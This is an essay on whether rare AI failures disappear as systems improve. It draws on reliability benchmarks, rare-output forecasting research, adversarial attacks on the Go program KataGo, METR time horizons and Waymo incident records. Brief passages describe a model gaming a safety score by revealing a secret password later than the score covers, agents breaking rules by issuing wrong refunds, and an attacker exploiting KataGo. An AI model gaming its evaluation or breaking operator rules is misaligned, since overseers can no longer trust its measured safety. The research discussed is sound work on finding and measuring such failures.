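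Angell and colleagues removed one of the limitations by using importance sampling to estimate the chance of any harmful answer, rather than the chance of one chosen sentence. They then used 30% of their reworded requests to accurately predict the worst risk among the other 70%. But this was a mild test because they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the larger group had other versions of itself in the smaller one.

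Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecasts on messages marked as toxic that real users had sent to chatbots. They measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, in one example by a factor of about 60.

A likely reason is that real messages are more varied than queries written to a single set of instructions. Schwarzer and Niekum describe a prompt that turns up once in a hundred million uses and is likely to get a model to do something it should refuse. A test with a million prompts has about a 1% chance of including it, but in ten billion uses it would come up about a hundred times. If the model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its score on this one, no method of extrapolating from them can predict the failure.

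Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly divided a large set of inputs into a small test and a large deployment, used the test to forecast the worst scores in the deployment, and trained the model to make the forecast more accurate. A model that always fails is also easy to forecast, so the training mostly avoided changes that would make the model riskier. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, the training reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60 and made the model much less likely to reveal the password.

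A model could improve its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply than the score covers. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by generating 8,064 longer replies from each of several versions of a larger model. The original revealed the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none. They tried the training only on models with up to eight billion parameters, and tested it only on new inputs of the same kinds as those in the training set. Someone still has to think of or come across a rare kind of input before the training can make that input's effects predictable.

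## Do rare failures disappear as systems improve?

Finding rare failures takes effort that researchers could otherwise spend on better general methods. That effort would matter less if general progress removed those failures anyway. The hypothesis is that giving a model more data, more computing power or a better design improves it on unusual cases as well as ordinary ones.

The weak version of the hypothesis is that failures in unusual cases become less frequent as ordinary performance improves. The strong version is that they fall so quickly, in every kind of case that matters, that developers can stop looking for them. Suppose a translation service makes mistakes in 40% of the messages written in a certain dialect, and a new model halves that rate. This fits the weak version. But if the better model attracts three times as many speakers of the dialect, the number of messages with mistakes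 will rise by 50%.

### Image classifiers on new photographs

The best early evidence for the hypothesis comes from image classification. By 2019, researchers had spent about a decade choosing methods by their scores on the same few test sets, and some suspected that the methods had become fitted to quirks of those particular images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

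Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, a loss equal to about five years of progress. But each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test with about 1.1. If researchers had merely fitted their methods to the old tests, the gains should have been smaller on the new images than on the old ones.

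Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern much more widely in *Accuracy on the Line*. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. After they stretched both scales near 0% and 100%, the points lay close to a straight line. This held for satellite photographs from later years and wildlife cameras in new places, and across many model designs, training times and amounts of training data. Researchers who wanted a classifier for an unfamiliar forest could therefore do well by picking the one that scored best on familiar forests.

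The pattern was weaker for some artificial distortions and for tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models that scored nearly the same on slides from hospitals in the training data could score very differently on slides from the new hospital.

A model can also do much better on unusual cases than its score on a standard test would predict. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet, matched an older network's 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. On a set of photographs that researchers had picked because a similar older network got them wrong, CLIP scored 77.1% and the older network 2.7%. That selection exaggerates the contrast, but CLIP also did far better on drawings and on objects in odd positions. People who trust general progress can fairly count this as a success, since CLIP's developers used broader data instead of fixing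 these cases one by one. But anyone who compared only the ImageNet scores would have missed the improvement.

An average over shifted data can hide failures, just as an average over familiar data can. Suppose a better classifier raises accuracy from 70% to 80% on nine-tenths of the new images and lowers it from 60% to 40% on the rest. Its overall accuracy still rises, from 69% to 76%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard collections of shifted data for groups of images on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. They found such groups, some of which made up more than half of the collection. A classifier that gets better at using grass to recognise cows would behave this way, because its accuracy would rise on cows in fields and fall on cows on beaches.

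These results support the weak version of the hypothesis for average accuracy on many kinds of natural shift, but they do not support the strong version.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues asked a similar question about AI agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, whose questions call for web browsing, reading files or several steps of reasoning. They used 165 of its 466 questions. The second was τ-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

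Each agent tried each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, so differences between runs came from sources such as rounding and server load. They also used another model to reword each task in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and used a language model to check the record for broken rules.

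From these runs they calculated twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same.
- Robustness covers how much accuracy survives faults, changed formats and rewording.
- Predictability covers whether an agent's confidence matches its results.
- Safety covers how often an agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

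Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs in which the agent succeeds. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all or none of them, 0.36 if it succeeds in one or four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in two or three.

| Successful runs out of five | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

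Suppose one agent always approves the same six of ten valid refund requests and always rejects the other four. A second agent approves each request in three out of five runs. Both are right 60% of the time, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.04. The airline could find the four kinds of request that the first agent mishandles and send them to a person, but the second agent might give any customer the wrong answer.

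Over the 24 months, accuracy rose a great deal, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low in all the models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to attempt a task. Most agents handled broken tools and changed formats well. Oddly, rewording the instructions caused more trouble, even though a paraphrase isn't a real obstacle like a failed tool.

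Recent models did improve noticeably in two ways. They broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. They were also better calibrated: when they reported 80% confidence, they were right closer to 80% of the time. Calibration alone does not help a user choose which answers to check. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not show which tasks it failed. Recent models became better at distinguishing their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest did worse than their predecessors.

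The newer agents may have failed much less often than the old ones, despite the small rise in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, so a better agent can score lower. Suppose an old agent always solves two tasks out of ten and never solves the other eight, so its outcome consistency is 1. A new agent always solves seven and solves the other three in four runs out of five. It is at least as good on every task, and its accuracy is 94% instead of 20%, but its consistency is only 0.81. The robustness scores work similarly. If rewording the instructions cuts one agent's accuracy from 20% to 18% and another's from 80% to 72%, both score 0.9, even though the second completes four times as many of the reworded tasks. The study is therefore good evidence that the remaining failures were still hard to anticipate, but weaker evidence about how many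 there were.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable, so nobody needs to measure reliability separately. They agree that this holds for a perfect model, which always succeeds and can truthfully report complete confidence. But they reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and will probably remain so because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can still differ in the way the two refund agents do. This difference matters because developers can repair a fixed set of failures much more easily than a changing one.

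The reply is convincing about frontier research, where the tasks keep getting harder, but less so about a fixed job such as sorting a company's invoices, where a model's accuracy can approach 100% and stay there. Because (2p − 1)² is never less than 1 − 4(1 − p), an agent with 99.9% accuracy must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.996, so measuring consistency adds almost nothing. Measuring severity can still be informative, because the one failure in a thousand may be a misplaced comma or a million-dollar payment to the wrong account.

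### Three attempts at everyday tasks

Results from newer models support the hypothesis somewhat better. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in November 2026 on 100 everyday tasks based on real requests, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. It ran the models in five harnesses (the software through which a model reads files and takes actions), except for one model, which ran in only four. Each combination of model, harness and reasoning effort had three attempts at each task.

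The second row of the table below shows what would happen if every task were equally hard for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its attempts were independent.

| | Single attempts that succeed (pass@1) | At least one success in three (pass@3) | Three successes in three (pass^3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, measured | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, if all tasks were equally hard | 62.5% | 94.7% | 24.4% |
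| Average of all models and harnesses | 44.4% | 61.2% | 28.2% |

The measured figures are much closer together than the calculated ones because some tasks are easy for the model and others are too hard. On average, Astra succeeded in all three attempts on about 49% of the tasks, failed all three on 25%, and had mixed results on 26%. Retrying therefore helps less than it would if the attempts were independent, and requiring three successes lowers the success rate less.

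Of the tasks that Astra solved at least once, it solved 65% every time. The average across all models and harnesses was 46%, so Astra, the most accurate model, was also more dependable than average on tasks it could solve. Rabanser and colleagues' formula gives a smaller difference, with a consistency of 0.77 for Astra and 0.71 for the average, because it also gives a full score for tasks that a model fails every time.

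Some of the inconsistency comes from the grading. Koc and colleagues used a language model to grade 90 of the tasks, and when it graded 40 unchanged answers repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. The standard was also strict. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant but only 152 passed, mostly because the others didn't name all the files that supported the choice.

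More capable models did not always behave more safely. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the fourth-highest pass rate but failed at least one safety requirement in 20.6% of its runs, compared with 9.4% for Astra. Across all models, about a tenth of attempts that met every correctness requirement still failed a safety requirement. Some safety requirements are partly about completeness, such as mentioning who will collect a child from school, so the figures overstate how often an agent did something dangerous.

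### Humanity's First Exam

If general progress removed rare failures, we would expect them to have disappeared first from tasks that people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) with 544 elementary prompts and 18 models. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

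The prompts form 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variations that keep the same logic but change the wording, objects or layout. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly four times, for a total of 16 correct answers. This strict score is called family pass^4.

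The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but their average family pass^4 was 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 was 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2's was 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. Yet all the models could usually find the right answers at some point. For the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues highlight, family pass@4, which requires only one success in four attempts, was at least 98.5%.

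Astra's fall from 97.8% to 92.4% is much smaller than random errors would have produced. If Astra had a 2.2% chance of error on every answer, independently of the others, it would get all 16 right in only 0.978^16, or 70%, of families. By the same calculation, models with single-attempt scores of 96% to 98% would have family scores of 52% to 72%, well below the 85.8% that the top five averaged. The models' errors must therefore cluster in certain prompts or families.

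Errors are easier to manage when they cluster in known kinds of tasks. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Mistakes about positions, directions or paths in a picture made up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects another 23%. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these tasks than with text and symbols. Users therefore have more reason to check a leading model's answers when it reads diagrams than when it edits letters.

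None of these scores estimates how often a model fails in everyday use. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues tested candidate original prompts four times each on five models and kept a prompt only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. A prompt had a 64% chance of passing this filter if each answer had a 5% chance of being wrong, but only a 2% chance if each had a 0.1% chance. The researchers also wanted prompts that it would seem absurd for a leading model to fail. The exam therefore over-represents easy-looking questions that models get wrong.

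People make mistakes on these questions too. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each original prompt correctly, but their average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%, below the leading models' scores on the exam.

Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that frontier models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its release. This is what the hypothesis predicts, and the newest models weren't used to choose the prompts. But some of the apparent improvement comes from selecting prompts that earlier models had failed. A prompt included because of one unlucky answer would probably look easier the next time, even with the same model.

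### Go programs and unusual play

Go programs have improved much more than AI systems have on most tasks, but a serious weakness remained. They have been stronger than the best human players since about 2017. They learned mainly by playing millions of games against themselves, and KataGo, a leading free program, is far above the human level in ordinary play.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. Even amateurs could beat this program, but it won against KataGo by steering the game into a kind of position that KataGo misjudged badly. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the approach and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

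Two players who are both trying to play well hardly ever reach such a position, which probably explains why self-play didn't correct the mistake. KataGo got better at the positions that came up in its games. Letting the program calculate further before each move made the attack succeed less often but did not stop it.

Developers then tried to repair the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied three attempts in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) and trained a new attacker against each repaired program.

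| Repair | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training | 91% |
| The researchers trained attackers and defenders in turn, over nine rounds | 81% |
| The researchers replaced the network with one of a different design | 78% |

Some of the repairs worked well against known attacks, but the new attackers found other ways to win, most of them variations on the original weakness. The defenders had learned to handle the examples in their training without learning the general idea that connects them, which a human player can grasp after seeing a few games.

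Go should be a favourable case for such repairs, because the rules are exact, a computer can play any number of practice games, and an opponent can only place stones. The failure of three serious attempts is therefore strong evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis when somebody is searching for weaknesses. It is much weaker evidence about failures that arise by chance. Someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games can rely on it nearly all the time, and would have gained little if its developers had delayed its release until they could repair this weakness.

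### What a 50% time horizon leaves out

The most widely cited measure of general progress is METR's time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model. Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph* that METR fits a curve to the model's success rates, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

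A model with a 27-hour horizon fails about half the time on tasks of that length. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter. For example, it estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. A simple curve through both points gives the chance of success on a task of length t as 1/(1 + t/h), where h is the 50% horizon.

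The table below shows what this curve would imply for a model with a 27-hour horizon. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the curve keeps its shape, the delay between reaching 50% reliability and reaching a given higher level will be the same for tasks of any length. The last column shows this delay for each level.

| Chance of success | Length of task | Delay behind the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
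| 50% | 27 hours | None |
| 80% | 6 hours 45 minutes | 7 months |
| 99% | 16 minutes | 2 years |
| 99.9% | 1.6 minutes | 3 years |
| 99.9999% | 0.1 seconds | 6 years |

If the assumptions are right, this is a good argument for the optimists. Models would become highly reliable at a task some time after they could first do it, without any special effort. A company that could wait two years would get 99% success on tasks that today's models complete half the time.

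The lower rows depend on the shape of the curve far from the data METR fitted it to. If task length were all that mattered, the same model would fail a ten-second task about once in 9,700 attempts. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% of the answers wrong, and many of those questions take a person only seconds. The comparison is rough, because METR's tasks are mostly software and the exam consists of prompts, often with pictures, that other models had failed. But it shows that a short task can be difficult for reasons that have little to do with length, and a curve based on length alone can't predict such failures.

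METR would also need many more tasks to measure a 99% horizon directly. Those tasks would have to be almost free of errors, because if one in a hundred has a wrong answer key, even a perfect model will score only 99%. Nearly half of τ-bench's airline tasks had errors. Even the 50% horizons are uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had little evidence of where its ability ended.

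Long tasks provide some indirect evidence about rare errors. If a task has 1,000 steps and any uncorrected error ruins it, an agent that completes it half the time must make such an error in only about 0.07% of steps. Longer horizons therefore suggest that agents are making fewer errors or getting better at correcting them. Some of the improvement may come from the harness, since software that saves progress and retries failed steps can help the same model finish longer tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists how to divide credit between model and harness as an unsolved measurement problem. It also warns that researchers disagree about whether METR's trend carries over to messier work.

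Data from inside AI companies may help settle that disagreement. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that from June to October, the length of real tasks OpenAI's models completed internally with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam concludes that the gap between benchmarks and actual work is widening. But the data cover only five months at one company, and METR found in November that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

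METR lists several ways the tasks in its original study differed from real work. A computer could score all of them, none involved other agents, and very few severely penalised a single mistake. An agent could therefore delete the wrong file, notice the error, restore the file and still succeed. When an agent can't undo a mistake, as when it sends a payment or a confidential email, its time horizon may be much shorter than the one METR measures.

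## What have driverless cars shown about rare events?

Driverless cars are the longest public test of whether engineers can leave unusual cases for later. The test began in 2004, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. None finished, and the best drove about seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and in 2007 six finished a course through a mock town with other traffic. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo, and within about two years its cars had driven ten chosen 100-mile routes without a person taking over.

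Confident forecasts followed. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. But Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix only in 2020, and reached San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is a road-safety institute that US insurers fund.)

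UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and that it now operates in 15 markets. Tesla had 42 driverless vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

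### Why it took so long

A car could complete many 100-mile drives without help and still be far more dangerous than a human driver, because Americans have a reported crash only about once in 500,000 miles. Once cars could make such drives, much of the remaining work concerned situations that seldom come up in 100 miles, so these situations probably explain a large part of the delay. Engineers also had to improve ordinary skills, such as driving in dense traffic.

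One unusual crash contributed to the end of the driverless car service run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it thought the company had misrepresented what happened. General Motors stopped funding the service a year later, citing competition and the cost of expanding.

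Money and politics have also slowed Waymo. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that Waymo buys cars that retail for at least $57,000, pays remote and local staff to support them, and is not yet profitable. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that officials in some of the largest US cities remain reluctant to allow the service because they fear traffic disruption and lost driving jobs. Better handling of rare events would reduce the disruption but make the job losses more likely.

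### How many miles would be enough?

Companies also had to show that their cars were safe. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, calculated how many miles this would take if companies relied on test drives. It used the rates of crashes, injuries and deaths for US drivers in 2013.

| What the miles should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
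|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row is the rule of three. The second row requires about 96 deaths, because chance makes the count of a rare event vary by roughly its square root, and 1.96/√96 is 20%. For the third row, Kalra and Paddock used

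n = a × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(h − a))²

where n is the number of miles, h is the human rate and a is the car's rate. The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A smaller improvement is much harder to detect. If the cars had 5% fewer deaths instead of 20% fewer, the answer would be 215 billion miles.

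A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish a death rate by test driving before they released their cars. These mileage estimates are optimistic because they treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

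Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly the minimum in the table, but that minimum applies only if nobody dies. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the rate for human drivers includes deaths regardless of fault. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

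Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers may not take 11 billion miles. If their death rate were 80% below the human rate, an exact version of the same calculation gives about 580 million miles. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so it could reach that total in roughly a year and a half. The result would still depend on finding the right human rate for comparison, since the national rate includes motorcycles, country roads and freeways. Kalra and Paddock were right that the evidence could not be collected before release, because only a large commercial fleet could drive enough miles.

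### Injuries and minor crashes

There is already enough data to compare injuries. The table below compares the number of crashes Waymo's cars had, whoever was at fault, with the number Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
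| An airbag opened in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Three is a small number, but the upper end of its 95% range is about nine, which would still be an 85% reduction.

These results depend on how Waymo estimates the human figures. It uses police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Location matters because human drivers' expected injury rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries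 in this way.

The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so some critics think the comparison mostly shows the value of modern equipment such as automatic braking, Infobae reports. An analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, done by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, partly addresses this criticism. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all human drivers and 90% fewer than human drivers in recent cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Both comparisons still include drunk and distracted drivers.

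Waymo's researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them, which cover 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. In the 7.1-million-mile study, the rate of injury crashes was 80% lower than for human drivers, and the advantage has persisted as the fleet has grown.

IIHS made its own comparison, using crashes from 2021 to 2024. It had to remove duplicate records and judge from each description whether an ordinary driver would have reported the crash to the police. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction in all police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's crash rate was 4%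 higher than that of human drivers.

IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies did not publish their driverless mileage. Tesla says its robotaxis have caused no injuries, but without its mileage we can't tell how low a rate that implies.

Most of the crashes that remain are ordinary. About half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Careful driving does little to prevent a crash when the driver behind isn't paying attention.

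All this is good evidence for releasing a method once it works well in ordinary conditions. Waymo's cars have prevented many injuries even though they have repeatedly mishandled unusual situations over the past year.

### Stopped school buses

In the US, drivers must normally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, officials found that Waymo's cars often slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove past it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports 19 violations in Austin, one of them while a student was crossing, and six in Atlanta.

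Companies could have found this through testing. School buses stop every school day, so a large fleet meets them constantly, even if a single car rarely does. The law is clear, and a company can hire a bus and try different approaches on a closed course.

Waymo changed its software in November 2025 and issued a formal recall in December. (A recall of a driverless car often just means a software update.) The problem continued. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The software was right to refer the case to a person, but the worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

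The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it solved the problem. Waymo refused, according to CNA's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*. On November 9, 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating whether the recall had worked, since most violations came after it. Waymo says it has made further improvements and has received no citations since March. That suggests the later changes helped, although Waymo can be cited only if somebody notices a violation.

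### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to more than 137,000 customers in San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as one where everyone stops and takes turns, but many of them stopped and requested help from remote staff, who could not keep up.

According to GSMinfo, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand. One car blocked an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed firefighters on their way to the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times. The company suspended its service after the mayor demanded it.

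The failure came from many cars needing help at once, so a test with one car at one dark traffic light would probably have gone well. Suppose 20 remote workers each take a minute to answer a request, so they can answer 1,200 an hour. If 1,000 cars normally send one request every two hours, the workers receive 500 an hour and are idle more than half the time. If a power cut makes each car send four an hour, the workers receive 4,000, and the backlog grows by 2,800 every hour. Waymo could have found this problem by simulating a citywide power cut or by calculating how many requests one would produce.

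Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. It planned to give them information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer requests. This addresses the cause of the overload, but any other event that prompts requests from many cars at once could cause another. The mayor's office has since concluded that robotaxis work well in normal conditions but fail in unusual ones, and it keeps them away from large events.

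### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025. On May 18, 2026, seven of its cars drove between traffic cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled its whole fleet. The recall filing gave two possible causes: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second kind of mistake is harder to find by testing, because a car might pass separate tests on cones and on hazards and fail only when it meets both at once.

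Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways in July. On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed section of Highway 101. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the next day, another tried to get past police vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California banned Waymo from its freeways on November 11, and the company then stopped using freeways in the rest of the country.

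Roadworks are common, and after May Waymo knew that its cars had trouble with them. The November incidents are therefore evidence against the idea that developers can wait for a failure and then fix it. Attempts to repair KataGo similarly corrected known examples without removing the general weakness. There were no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, but the state was concerned about the construction workers there, who have little protection from a car at freeway speed.

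*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a fix when it announced the recall. The second followed a collision in which a car was obeying a police officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished the update for this second problem on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Tests with police officers in plain view would not have revealed the problem.

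Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so its 82% reduction in injury crashes doesn't measure how safe the cars are on freeways.

### Choosing which situations to meet

Driverless-car companies prepare for some unusual situations, but not all of them, and restrict where and when their cars drive. IIHS classifies Waymo's cars as Level 4, which means they do all the driving but only under certain conditions. Level 5 cars, which would drive under all conditions, do not exist.

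Waymo and Tesla have concentrated on the warm southern states, and Tesla carries passengers only in Texas and Florida. Waymo's cars also stay on roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Before opening in a new place, Waymo runs trials on closed courses and then tests on public roads in stages, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

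Restrictions can also make up for a skill the car lacks. In April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep and slowed down but did not stop, and floodwater swept it off the road. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* describes how Waymo removed roads with a high risk of flooding from its service area while its engineers worked on the software. By October the company said it had fixed the problem. A restriction like this works only if the company knows where the danger is, and nobody could have known in advance where the San Francisco power cut would happen.

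Simulation lets developers practise situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for known kinds of crash, but this method can't reveal kinds that are missing from the records.

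*TeraSim* (2025) tries to find unknown dangers by simulating ordinary traffic instead of a list of prepared scenes. In about 6,000 runs, the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as a human driver. The simulator gave the software perfect information about the vehicles around it, so the test left out mistakes in perception. The test also worked quickly because crashes were so frequent. A system as safe as a person would crash about once in 540,000 simulated miles, and the result would depend much more on whether the simulated drivers made rare mistakes as often as real ones do.

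Remote workers handle some of the situations that the software cannot. This arrangement has two main weaknesses. A worker can be wrong, as happened with the school bus in Austin, and too many cars can need a worker at once, as happened during the power cut.

### A growing fleet

Critics reply that a company can't deal with unusual cases once and for all, because a larger fleet keeps encountering new ones. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015, so they probably would not have encountered a given kind of event that occurs once in 100 million miles. Waymo's cars now drive about 200 million miles a year, so they would encounter it about twice a year.

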